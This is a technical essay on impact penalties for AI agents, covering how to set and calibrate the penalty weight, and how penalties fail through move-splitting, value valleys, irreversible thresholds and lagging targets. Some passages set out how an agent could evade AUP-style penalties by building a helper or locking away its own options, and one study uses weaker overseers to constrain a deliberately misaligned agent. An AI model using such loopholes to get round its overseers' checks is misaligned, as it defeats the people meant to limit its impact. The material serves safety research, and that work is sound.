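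*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) gives conditions under which a safe range exists. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alexander Turner, who led the work on AUP. Each plan has a utility u between 0 and 1 and an impact I, and the agent picks the plan with the highest u − λI. The agent switches to a more ambitious plan once λ falls below that plan's extra utility divided by its extra impact.

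Suppose that satisfactory plans have utilities from 0.4 to 0.7 and an impact of at most 1, while every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. The best satisfactory plan offers at least 0.3 more utility than any unsatisfactory one, for at most 1 more unit of impact. The agent therefore becomes useful by the time λ has fallen to 0.3. A catastrophe offers at most 0.6 more utility than a satisfactory plan and adds at least 9 units of impact, so the agent can't prefer one until λ is below 0.6/9, or 0.067. The safe range therefore spans at least a factor of 4.5. In general the factor is

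[(I_cat − I_sat) / I_sat] × [(u_high − u_low) / (1 − u_low)]

where I_cat is the smallest impact of any catastrophe, I_sat is the largest impact of a satisfactory plan, and u_high and u_low are the ends of the satisfactory range.

The designer needs only these four estimates and doesn't have to list every possible plan. But TurnTrout concedes that reasoning about them will be informal, and the estimate for catastrophes is the hardest. It requires an impact measure that gives a high score to every disaster, including those nobody has thought of.

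The factor also doesn't determine where the designer should start, since λ = 1 may already be too low. TurnTrout suggests setting 1/λ to the impact of making one paperclip and then raising it by that amount each time. Because no plan is worth more than 1, an agent that can avoid any penalty by doing nothing will never accept an impact above 1/λ, so its limit is one paperclip's worth of impact at first, then two, and so on.

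That guarantee fails if utility has no upper limit. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Only a λ above 10⁹⁵⁰ would deter the agent from it, so he preferred a hard limit on impact. Turner replied that utility in his argument is bounded between 0 and 1.

Capping utility, as Armstrong and Levinstein do with u, is a better way to impose this bound than dividing every utility by the largest one. Division would leave all the reasonable plans close to 0, so the 0.3 in the calculation and the safe range would both shrink to almost nothing. But the cap must apply to the total. A reinforcement learner that can earn up to 1 a minute at γ = 0.99 can earn a discounted total of up to 100, so it may accept 100 times as much impact as a cap of 1 suggests.

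### Setting a budget and letting training find λ

A designer who knows how much change is acceptable can specify that amount and let the training program find λ. After each round of training, the program applies the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(change − budget))

where η is a step size that sets how strongly λ reacts.

The short-sighted valve agent with an off-target cost of 0.5 moves 5/(0.5 + λ) points when it is 10 points from its target. If the designer wants moves of at most 2 points, the budget for the squared change is 4 and the right λ is 2. If the target were 50 points away, the right λ would be 12. The designer doesn't have to work out either value of λ, because the budget is the same in both cases.

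Depending on the step size η, λ can overshoot its final value or approach it slowly. If λ starts at 0, the valve jumps 10 points in the first round and exceeds its budget by 96. With η = 0.05, λ then rises to 4.8 and the next move is only 0.9 points. Because the unused budget is small, λ falls slowly, and the moves take about 25 updates to get within 10% of 2 points. With a step size ten times smaller, λ approaches 2 from below and the valve exceeds its budget in every round. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the same trade-off in safe reinforcement learning, where a λ that is too small lets the agent break limits while it learns, and one that starts too large slows the learning.

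Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat these swings as a control problem. The ordinary update responds to the accumulated excess. They add one term for the present excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, and report better results on a standard set of safety tasks. However, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and the ordinary update on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. A very large λ can also destabilise training by itself, so *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the training steps small without changing the trade-off.

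A budget is still easier to work with than a fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for updating λ, 15 did. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient. With damped updates, the method also solved the cos x problem, which no fixed coefficient can solve. A λ that never stops growing is often a sign that the agent cannot meet the budget.

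Sometimes the designer knows how well the agent must perform the task but not how much change that requires. For this case, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, train an agent to minimise its control effort while keeping its reward above a floor, which they set at 0.9 out of 1 per step in three simulated tasks. A heating agent could similarly move the valve as little as possible while keeping the room within a degree of 20. An agent can meet such a floor on average and still fall below it at times, so Bohez and colleagues also train a network that sets a separate λ for each state.

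### Adjusting λ while the agent works

Training can only fit λ to the training environment, and Ramirez and colleagues warn that an agent that respects a limit there may break it on new data. One response is to keep adjusting λ after deployment, using the harm people observe. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) introduced a rule for this and tested it on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, where the rule adjusted the weight on keeping away from pedestrians. With a reasonable step size the robot had no collisions, but with a step size near zero the weight rose too slowly and the robot hit pedestrians.

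*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which William Overman and Mohsen Bayati published in May 2026, applies the rule to an AUP-style penalty. Several overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The agent picks the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty, and someone or something then reports a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1. The rule is

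λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η(loss_t − α)

where α is the average loss that the designer is willing to accept.

Suppose the valve starts every day at 40 with a target of 50. Leaving it alone has a utility of 0 and no penalty. Moving it to 45 has a utility of 3 and a penalty of 2. Jumping to 50 has a utility of 5 and a penalty of 10, and sets off a pressure alarm, which counts as a loss of 1. With α = 0.1, η = 0.4 and λ starting at 0, the first four updates are:

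| Day | λ | Score for 45 | Score for 50 | Choice | Loss | Update | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 50 | 1 | +0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.28 | 1.40 | 45 | 0 | −0.4 × 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 2.36 | 1.80 | 45 | 0 | −0.4 × 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 2.44 | 2.20 | 45 | 0 | −0.4 × 0.1 | 0.24 |

The agent prefers the jump whenever λ is below 0.25, so it sets off the alarm again on day 5. λ then rises to 0.60 and takes nine harmless days to fall back to 0.24. From then on, the alarm goes off every ten days. The rule meets its 10% target, but only by bringing back the harm whenever the agent has been safe for a while, even though the agent could always have moved to 45 without causing harm.

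Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ_0)/η + 1] / T

where λ_0 is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. The proof is short. Adding up all the updates shows that the average loss equals α + (λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT), where λ_T is the weight after T updates. Above λ̄ the agent does no harm, so λ can only fall from there. One update adds at most η, so λ never exceeds λ̄ + η, provided it didn't start above that. Substituting this maximum for λ_T gives the bound.

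In the valve example λ̄ is 1.5, so the bound is 0.1 + 4.75/T. This is too loose to be useful after four days, but it guarantees an average loss below 15% after 100 days and below 10.5% after 1,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. Starting at λ̄ instead of 0 reduces the second term to 1/T. The rule is then an automatic version of lowering λ from a safe start, except that it lowers λ until harm occurs.

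The bound needs a baseline action that is harmless in every situation. Leaving a closed valve closed would not qualify on a freezing night. The overseers must also give every other action some penalty. If they score a harmful action the same as the baseline, no λ deters the agent from choosing it, and if they score it only slightly higher, λ̄ is very large. If the penalty for the jump had been 1 instead of 10, and the agent could only jump or stay put, the alarm would have gone off 14 days in a row before λ was high enough.

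The losses must be observable too. Late reports do little damage, since a delay of up to D steps adds only D/T to the bound, and random errors in the reports average out. But a judge who consistently understates the loss by 0.05 can raise the true average by 0.05 permanently. As written, the rule can also push λ below zero after a long harmless period, which would reward the agent for actions that alarm the overseers. The designer can prevent this by stopping λ at zero, without losing the guarantee.

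Overman and Bayati tested the rule on two text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions for honesty, fairness and similar qualities. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. Each result is the average of ten 100-step runs, with η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0.

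| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

At the 10% target, violations in the first game fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. Rewards varied by about 8 between runs, so the drop in reward may be due to chance. The loss was clearer in the second game, where the reward was 24% lower at the same target. Violations stayed much closer to their targets than the theory guarantees for such short runs. If λ̄ were 1, for example, the bound after 100 steps would exceed the target by 11 percentage points.

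The games also met the theory's conditions unusually well. Sonnet 4.5, which also rated the actions for the player, counted the violations in every available action. That count defined both the baseline and the loss, so the baseline was harmless by definition and each loss was available to the rule immediately. A building manager has no such count, and may not learn of a damaged joint until months later.

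### Average rates and rare disasters

Suppose the jump to 50 floods the building instead of setting off an alarm. The designer lowers α to 1% and starts λ at 0.6, well above the 0.25 at which the agent begins to jump. Each harmless day lowers λ by 0.004, so on day 89 the agent jumps and floods the building. λ then rises by almost 0.4, too late to prevent the flood. The rule lowers the penalty after any long period without harm, but such a period can mean either that the agent is too cautious or that a rare disaster has not happened yet.

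A stricter target doesn't solve this. Multiplying the bound by T gives a limit on total loss of αT + (λ̄ − λ_0)/η + 1, so even with α = 0 and the safest starting weight, the guarantee allows one full loss. Since no loss can exceed 1, a designer who wants a flood to count a thousand times as much as an alarm has to score each alarm as 0.001, and the rule then hardly responds to alarms. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

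Methods that fit λ during training have the same weakness, because they also control an average. *Saute RL* compared several of them on a task in which a simulated car had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Without any penalty, the average safety cost was 19.9, and the worst 1% of runs had costs above 68. The method of Stooke and colleagues lowered the average to 13.7, but its worst 1% of runs had costs above 83. The paper's own method aims to keep every run within a safety budget, and includes the remaining budget in the agent's state so the agent can account for it at every step. Its average cost was 0.2, and at least 99% of its runs had no cost.

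## Failure when the objective is non-linear

A well-chosen λ helps little if the penalty has the wrong shape for the task. The rule that closes a fixed fraction of the gap comes from a model that assumes every bit of progress brings some benefit and the effects of a move grow smoothly with its size. Real tasks often break both assumptions. Another weakness of the quadratic penalty, present even when both assumptions hold, is that an agent can reduce it by splitting a move into smaller ones.

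### Splitting a large change into small ones

With the penalty ½λ(change)² and λ = 1, an agent that moves the valve by 10 points in one step incurs a penalty of 50. The total penalty falls to 5 if it takes ten steps of 1 point, and to 0.5 if it takes a hundred steps of 0.1. In general, the total penalty for n equal steps is 50/n.

The agent moves gradually only because of this saving, so a designer can't remove the saving and keep the gradual movement. But it means the penalty limits how fast the agent moves the valve but not how far. An agent that opens the valve by 0.1 points a minute takes it from 40 to 100 in ten hours for a total penalty of 3, while a single jump from 40 to a sensible setting of 50 incurs a penalty of 50.

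An agent can split a move by acting more often or by taking longer. For the first case, Gârleanu and Pedersen argue that the designer should hold fixed the cost per minute of moving at a given speed, rather than use the same λ for every trading frequency. With the same λ, cutting a trade in half would halve its total cost, because each half would cost a quarter as much as the whole, and a trader who could trade at every instant would pay nothing. If the valve's controller starts to act every six seconds instead of every minute, λ therefore has to be ten times as large. A hundred steps of 0.1 over ten minutes then cost 5, the same as ten steps of 1 did.

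Whether that correction is right depends on where the cost comes from. In their model, dealers want compensation for the risk of holding shares they have just bought. If dealers can always sell the shares by the next period, shorter periods mean less risk, and the cost does vanish. If selling takes a fixed time, the cost remains. For the valve, it depends on how long the pressure takes to settle. If it takes a minute, ten small moves within that minute probably disturb the pipe about as much as one large move.

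The correction does not prevent an agent from simply taking longer. The loss from being off target is usually what makes an agent hurry. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, study a trader who has to sell a block of shares by a deadline. The trader minimises expected cost by selling equal packets over all the available time. But the price may move in the meantime, so a risk-averse trader sells faster, at a pace that depends on the risk and not on the deadline. An agent whose goal can wait has no such reason to hurry, and its drift incurs almost no penalty.

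Almgren and Chriss also separate temporary effects on the price, which are gone by the next trade, from permanent ones. Splitting a sale into smaller trades doesn't reduce the cost of the permanent effects. Suppose every share sold lowers the price by 1 cent for the rest of the sale. A trader who sells ten shares one at a time gets 1 cent less for the second share, 2 cents less for the third and so on, and loses 45 cents in total. If the trader sells a tenth of a share at a time, the loss is 49.5 cents.

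This suggests fixing the problem by penalising the valve's distance from a fixed origin. Each step's penalty is the increase in ½(distance from 40)², so it is negative when the valve moves back towards 40. The penalty for the first point away from 40 is then 0.5, for the second 1.5 and for the tenth 9.5. The table compares this penalty with a proportional one and with the original.

| Penalty | 40 to 50 in one step | In 10 steps | In 100 steps | 40 to 100 in 600 steps |
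|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(change)² | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 per point moved | 50 | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Increase in ½(distance from 40)² | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1,800 |

Neither alternative rewards splitting a movement into smaller steps, so neither makes movement gradual. A designer who wants to limit both speed and distance has to add the distance penalty to the original penalty.

The distance penalty also has problems. As in the method by Griffin and others described earlier, its total depends only on where the run ends. With a discount factor of 0.99 a minute, that total shrinks to 37% of its full value in a run of 100 minutes, and to zero in a run that never ends. A penalty for every minute spent away from 40 doesn't shrink this way, but it keeps the valve from reaching a legitimate target. For example, a valve with a target of 50 settles at 48.3 if this penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the penalty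 for being off target has a weight of 0.5.

A fixed origin also goes out of date, and then it has the faults of a starting-state baseline. If the controller resets the origin to the current setting every night, the agent can again reduce its penalty by splitting a change into small steps, though more slowly. An agent that moves 1 point a day covers the 10 points for a total penalty of 5. It seems safer to let a person decide when to reset the origin.

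### Valleys between two good settings

In the examples so far, a valve setting halfway to the target was better than the starting setting. Now suppose the agent earns 1 a minute at a setting of 40 and 3 at a setting of 50, but −4 at every setting in between, because the pipes bang. The penalty is still ½(change)².

An agent that counts only the present minute never moves, because a small step lowers its reward from 1 to −4, and the full jump earns 3 but incurs a penalty of 50. An agent that looks ahead can accept a temporary loss for the higher reward after the crossing. Each minute in the valley earns it 5 less than staying at 40, so the penalties and lost reward for a crossing in n equal steps total 50/n + 5(n − 1).

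| Steps | Penalty for moving | Loss in the valley | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 10 | 26.7 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 15 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Three steps are best, and ten small ones are as bad as the jump. If the task ends at a fixed time, each extra step also gives the agent one less minute of the higher reward, so the loss per extra step is 7 instead of 5. Three steps are still best, with a total of 30.7, compared with 32 for two and 33.5 for four.

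The gains from crossing outweigh the losses only after 14 minutes at the new setting, so the agent crosses only if it gives those later minutes enough weight. It crosses with a discount factor of 0.95 but stays at 40 forever with a factor of 0.90. If it stays, an observer could not tell from its behaviour whether it had found the better setting and rejected it or had never found it. An agent that learns by trial and error may well not find it, because every small experiment ends in the valley between the two settings.

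The fixed-fraction rule does worst. If a designer programs the valve to close 37.1% of the gap each minute, it enters the valley at 43.7 and never quite reaches 50. Even if any setting within half a point of 50 counts as arrival, the valve takes seven minutes to get there. Gârleanu and Pedersen suggest that their model could also describe politicians, firms and central banks that respond to changing signals and find change costly. That seems reasonable where half a change brings half the benefit, but the model would be a bad guide for a country that wants to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right.

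A heavier penalty makes the failure worse because it keeps the agent in the valley longer. At λ = 1 the agent spends two minutes there, and at λ = 4 it takes five steps and spends four minutes there. It jumps straight across only if λ is below 0.28.

A designer who knows where the valley is would do better to exempt the whole move from 40 to 50 from the penalty, so that the agent makes it in one step. If the penalty were switched off only inside the valley, the agent would move in by 0.1 points, for a penalty of 0.005, and cross the rest without penalty a minute later. If nobody knows the valley's edges in advance, the penalty should start low in training and rise later, as in CATS, so that the agent has a chance to find the far side first.

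### Thresholds and changes that nobody can reverse

Suppose an old joint in the pipe cracks if the valve goes above 70. The valve is at 60, and the agent gets a reward of 2 for each point it opens the valve further. It opens the valve one point at a time. The first ten steps do no harm, but the eleventh takes the valve to 71 and cracks the joint.

The action-change penalty is 0.5 for each of the eleven steps. Any other formula that depends only on step size would also penalise them all equally, because the eleventh step is the same size as the others. Deterring that step requires λ above 4, which also deters the ten harmless ones. Even then, the agent can switch to half-point steps, which at λ = 4 earn 1 and incur a penalty of 0.5.

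A model of consequences gives the agent the missing input, so relative reachability or AUP would put almost the whole penalty on the eleventh step, as in the slow drift towards a burst pipe. The model doesn't have to include the exact threshold. Suppose it only predicts that the joint will crack somewhere between 60 and 80, with every point equally likely. The first step then has a 5% chance of cracking the joint, and the tenth, if the first nine were safe, has a 9% chance. If a crack means a loss of 100, the first step has an expected loss of 5 and earns only 2, so the agent stays at 60. An agent without such a model would take ten harmless steps as evidence that the eleventh was safe.

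Small chances of permanent damage also add up, as they did for the policy that occasionally slammed the valve shut. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) considers an agent that runs without anyone resetting its environment. If ε_t is the chance that step t leads to a state from which it cannot return, the chance that the agent is still safe after t steps is

(1 − ε_0)(1 − ε_1) … (1 − ε_(t−1))

If an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of getting trapped at each step, its chance of still being free is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. An agent whose environment resets every 100 steps faces a risk of about 10% in each run, but then starts again with everything intact. *REVERSAL-BENCH* concludes that agents without resets inevitably get trapped wherever they can't avoid such hazards completely. That is slightly too strong, because an agent may never get trapped, but only if its risk per step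 keeps falling fast enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a hundredth of its value with every step because the agent is learning, the agent has about a 37% chance of never getting trapped.

So where does the model come from? *Learning to Undo* (2025) builds a simple one from experience. Whenever the agent takes an action, the program notes the state and sets a deadline K steps later. If the agent is back in that state by the deadline, the result y is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The program then updates its estimate Φ of how reversible that action is in that state:

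Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy

where α is a small learning rate. If the environment doesn't change and the agent visits each state often enough, Φ approaches the probability of returning within K steps.

This measures whether the agent went back, not whether it could have. An agent that opens the valve and rightly leaves it open gets a 0, just like one that cracks the joint. The estimate also reacts slowly to rare accidents. If Φ starts at 0.5 and α is 0.1, one cracked joint lowers it only to 0.45. That may be good enough in a simulator, where the agent can crack thousands of joints, but not in a real building.

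Another common method trains a classifier to tell which of two states came first, on the assumption that an irreversible change looks wrong when played backwards. *REVERSAL-BENCH* argues that such statistical clues are unreliable and that one has to test in simulation whether the agent can return to the earlier state. For example, if an agent has only ever opened the valve, the data contain no instance of closing it, so opening it looks irreversible even when it isn't.

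For language models that use software tools, the order of the steps also matters. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are still possible, and that later steps may build on an assumption the agent never checked. The harm from a wrong action therefore includes its later consequences. A uniform penalty per step doesn't account for this, and a designer would do better to concentrate caution on early steps that can't be undone.

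*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that developers declare in advance how reversible each tool call is. A program then looks up the class from the declared record and the call's arguments, without consulting a model, so setting the valve to 65 could fall into a different class from setting it to 75. Another system, POLAR, searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the call, and rejects the call if it seems too hard to reverse. Declared records make the result more predictable, but people still have to use judgement when writing them. Checking one call at a time may also miss a threshold that several calls cross together. For example, ten messages that each reveal a harmless detail can together reveal a secret, and that disclosure can't be undone.

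If the designer knows where the threshold is, a limit is the obvious choice. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* puts its limit on harm ahead of the agent's task. It contrasts this order with a method by Saisubramanian and others that puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as a fixed loss of task performance allows. If the allowed loss is 10%, an agent using that method could still crack the joint if sparing it would reduce task performance by 11%.

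### Helpers and self-imposed restrictions

An agent that can model consequences can look for plans that its impact measure fails to count. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the early low-impact proposal, described two ways an agent might do this. *Impact Regularization*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, dates his main posts on them to February and July 2020.

The earlier argument concerns helpers, whose abilities AUP does not count. Suppose a heating agent would raise one of its auxiliary Q-values from 10 to 100, a change of 90, by taking over every boiler in the district. It could instead build a second agent that takes over the boilers and ensures that the first agent can still achieve exactly 10, whatever the first agent does. The change is then 0 at this step and every later one, even though the second agent has taken over all the boilers.

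Naiff and Goel explain in their review that the trick works only under two conditions. The agent must not control the helper, because the helper's abilities would then count as the agent's own, and building the helper must not incur a large penalty. They consider these conditions fairly loose, and add that the helper needn't be a machine, because an agent could persuade a person to do the work.

Whether a measure fails depends on what it penalises. A helper gets around a penalty on gains in the agent's ability but not one on losses, so relative reachability holds up better than AUP. A measure based directly on the state of the world, like the billions of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, counts the boilers no matter who controls them. But a stepwise inaction baseline includes all the work of a helper that is already running, because the helper keeps running if the agent does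 nothing for a step. Armstrong concluded that a helper could neutralise any of these penalties under this baseline.

Turner proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and penalising the agent only for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. A helper that works towards that goal would then seem to increase the ability being penalised. Armstrong answered that the helper only has to restrain the agent so that all the agent's actions are equally useless, while the helper pursues the goal at full strength. Turner accepted that an agent might still evade the penalty by restricting its own future behaviour, and he leaned towards thinking that no clean fix exists. He noted, however, that people had declared AUP doomed before over problems that turned out to be fixable, while Armstrong pointed to impact measures that had been broken after people declared them sound.

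Armstrong also argues that the penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that the agent would give up some reward now to restrict its later choices. This happens because AUP compares what the agent *could* do after each action, including things it doesn't intend to do.

Suppose a maintenance robot has to walk six steps down a corridor to reach its valve, and one auxiliary goal is to open a drain tap halfway along, which its task doesn't require. The robot starts four moves from the tap, passes within one move of it and ends four moves away. With γ = 0.9, the value of the tap goal rises from 0.66 to 0.90 and falls back, and these changes add up to a penalty of 0.49. If the robot can first lock itself out of the tap, so that the earliest it could open it is the eleventh move, the value drops at once from 0.66 to 0.35, a penalty of 0.31. The walk then adds no penalty, because no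 step changes when the robot could open the tap. At λ = 1, locking itself out reduces the robot's total penalty by 0.18, and it will do so if the minute lost is worth less than that.

This robot is harmless, but the same incentive could lead an agent to disable a safety valve it never planned to use. Armstrong traced the problem to measures that depend on the agent's own possible actions. If a measure compares only states of the world, the agent has no reason to limit its own options. Treating the lock as part of the state can make the agent formally consistent, but the robot still locks the tap.

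Turner agreed that the argument pointed to a central difficulty, and thought that solving it would do much to solve the helper problem too. But he also thought that an agent that gives up abilities it doesn't need, and gains only the narrow ones its task requires, may be just what a designer wants.

### Are impact measures worth pursuing?

The main argument for impact measures is still that they might limit the damage from a badly specified goal. Naiff and Goel add that the measure can be rough, because it has to be accurate only for low-impact plans. The agent should avoid the rest anyway. The measure can also use stand-ins for what people care about. A plan that makes the moon disappear, for example, would affect many things people value, even though few value the moon for its own sake. Naiff and Goel would also have the agent weigh impact against benefit, as an investor weighs risk against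 return. For example, it should not restrain someone it thinks might commit a crime, because the impact is large and the benefit doubtful.

Critics doubt that anyone can separate impact from values. A useful measure has to exclude the chaotic effects of almost any action, which requires a description of the world close to the one people use. Daniel Filan suspected that learning this description would take the same kind of human input as learning values directly, in which case one might as well learn the values. Excluding unpredictable effects is also risky because an agent that predicts better than the measure's designers could cause harm through effects that the measure leaves out.

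The loopholes involving helpers and self-imposed locks support a further objection that a capable optimiser will find the gaps in any imperfect measure, and that it is better to build agents that optimise less hard. Turner himself thought it more likely than not that some version of AUP would prevent side effects from agents less capable than humans, but unlikely that one simple formula would prevent catastrophes from more capable ones. By 2020 he valued the research mostly for clarifying why agents seek power.

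In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the penalty depends on the overseers' scores, not on the agent's own abilities. Besides the text games, Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. Weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and violations stayed close to the chosen targets. This weakens the helper argument, because an overseer can object when the agent builds a helper. But the overseer has to recognise that the agent is building one. The coding tasks were also independent of one another, so they didn't test plans that unfold over many steps.

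Paul Christiano raised a different doubt, about whether impact measures address the right danger. He thought that if things go wrong, the cause is more likely to be many AI systems changing the world faster than people can follow than one system making a single enormous change. With many systems, no individual agent needs to have a large impact. This is splitting again, with the change divided among agents instead of steps. If ten agents each open their own valve on the same main by 1 point, their quadratic penalties add up to 5, while one agent that changed the flow by as much with a single valve would receive a penalty of 50. To prevent this, a designer would have to measure the total change in the main and penalise all ten agents for it.

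## Failure when the target moves

Real targets keep moving, and an agent that adjusts gradually follows them late. The simplest gradual rule moves towards the present target without any forecast:

x_t = x_(t−1) + k(target_t − x_(t−1))

With an off-target cost q of 0.5 and a penalty weight λ of 2, the adjustment rate k is 0.371 for an agent that looks ahead and 0.2 for one that counts only the present minute.

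### Lag

Suppose the valve's target rises by 1 point a minute. Once the pursuit is steady, the valve ends every minute the same distance d below the target. The next rise widens the gap to d + 1, and the next move shrinks it to (1 − k)(d + 1), which must equal d again. Hence

d = (1 − k)/k

If the target moves 1 point a minute, the lag is 1.7 points for k = 0.371 and 4 points for k = 0.2. At 3 points a minute, the lag is three times as large. The valve moves as fast as the target, so the agent incurs the full penalty for movement and still lags behind.

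A target that jumps back and forth causes a different problem. Suppose it alternates between 60 and 40 every minute, and the valve ends up A points above 50 in one minute and A points below in the next. Then A = −A + k(10 + A), which gives

A = 10k/(2 − k)

or 2.3 points for k = 0.371 and 1.1 for k = 0.2. At the higher rate, the penalties for moving and for being off target add up to about 36 a minute. A valve that stayed at 50 would incur only 25, because each move of the gradual rule is undone a minute later. An agent that knew the pattern would move just 0.6 points to either side of 50.

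### Chasing noise

A higher k shortens the lag, but it also makes the agent react more to errors in its readings. If the true target is constant and each reading has an independent error with variance N, the variance of the valve's setting is Nk/(2 − k). At k = 1 the valve copies each error in full, so the variance is N. It falls to 23% of N at k = 0.371 and 11% at k = 0.2.

Now let the true target move too, in random steps with variance W. The average squared distance between the valve and the true target is

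[(1 − k)²W + k²N] / [k(2 − k)]

The W term is the loss from lag and the N term is the loss from noise. The table gives both losses for W = 1 and N = 4.

| k | Error from lag | Error from noise | Total | Average squared move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.26 | 0.21 | 4.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 1.78 | 0.44 | 2.22 | 0.29 |
| 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 2.25 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 |

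The total is smallest when

k²/(1 − k) = W/N

which engineers know as the steady state of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy readings. The same equation gives the best rate when readings are exact but change is costly and the agent does not discount the future, except that q/λ takes the place of W/N. An agent that faces both problems needs two rates, one for updating its estimate of the target and one for moving towards that estimate.

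The best rate depends on how far the target moves at each step. If the target's steps become three times as large, W rises from 1 to 9 and the best k rises from 0.39 to 0.75. An agent that keeps the old rate then has an average squared error of 6.3, about twice the 3.0 it would have if it switched to the new best rate.

### What a forecast repairs

An agent that aims at a weighted average of present and expected targets can remove most of the lag. If it knows that the target rises by 1 point a minute, it aims 1.48 points above the present target and ends each minute 0.21 points behind, compared with 1.7 for the simple rule. Discounting causes the remaining lag.

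Suppose the target reaches 50 and then falls by 1 point a minute, but the agent still expects it to rise. The table compares this agent with the simple rule and with an agent that learns of the reversal immediately.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50 | 49 | 48 | 47 | 46 | 45 |
| Old forecast | 49.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| No forecast | 48.3 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 47.2 | 46.4 |
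| Correct new forecast | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 45.2 |

In the first minute, the agent with the old forecast opens its valve further even though the valve is already above the target. The simple rule also opens its valve in that minute, but only because the valve is still below the target. If the agent keeps using the old forecast, its valve settles 3.2 points above the falling target, nearly twice as far from it as under the simple rule.

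Both agents make the same moves but stay 1.48 points apart, so only their off-target losses differ. While the drift lasts, the forecast lowers the loss by 0.71 a minute. Once the forecast is wrong, it eventually raises the loss by 1.81 a minute. Over long stretches, the forecast therefore has to be right about 72% of the time to be worth using.

The agent can keep re-estimating the drift, but that brings back the trade-off between lag and noise. If it averages the last five changes in the target, its estimate after the reversal falls from 1 to 0.6, then 0.2, then −0.2, so it expects a rise for two more minutes. A shorter average would react faster but would more often mistake random movements for a new trend.

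Some targets move unpredictably. If the target is a martingale, the best forecast of every later value is the present value, so the agent aims at the present target. *Best of Both Worlds Guarantees for Smoothed Online Quadratic Optimization* (2023) proves that exactly one rule is optimal in this case when the losses and the movement cost are quadratic. Even that rule's total cost grows in proportion to the length of the run.

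### Guarantees without forecasts

Research on smoothed online optimisation makes no assumption about how the target will move. In every round the agent sees a loss function f_t, picks an action x_t, and tries to minimise the sum over all rounds of

f_t(x_t) + ½(x_t − x_(t−1))²

The agent chooses each action without knowing later losses. The competitive ratio is its total cost divided by that of the best sequence of actions chosen in hindsight, in the worst case over all possible sequences of losses.

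Goel, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Online Balanced Descent*, solved this problem for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere at least as much as (m/2)x². They proved that no agent can guarantee a competitive ratio below

½(1 + √(1 + 4/m))

For the valve, m is q/λ, or 0.25, so the limit is 2.56.

The proof uses a long calm followed by a shock. Suppose the target stays at 40 for hours, and then for one minute the loss becomes so steep that the valve has to be at 50. An agent without a forecast has no reason to leave 40 early, so it jumps to 50 when the shock comes and incurs a penalty of 100. In hindsight, the best path goes through 41.4, 42.3, 43.7 and 46.1 in the last minutes before the shock, for a total cost of 39. One minute's warning is enough for most of this saving, since it reduces the cost from 100 to 56. Two minutes' warning reduces it to 45, and three minutes'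 to 41.

Goel and colleagues also found a method that achieves the limit exactly. In its simplest version, the agent considers only the present round but counts movement at a fraction of its real cost,

2/(1 + √(1 + 4/m))

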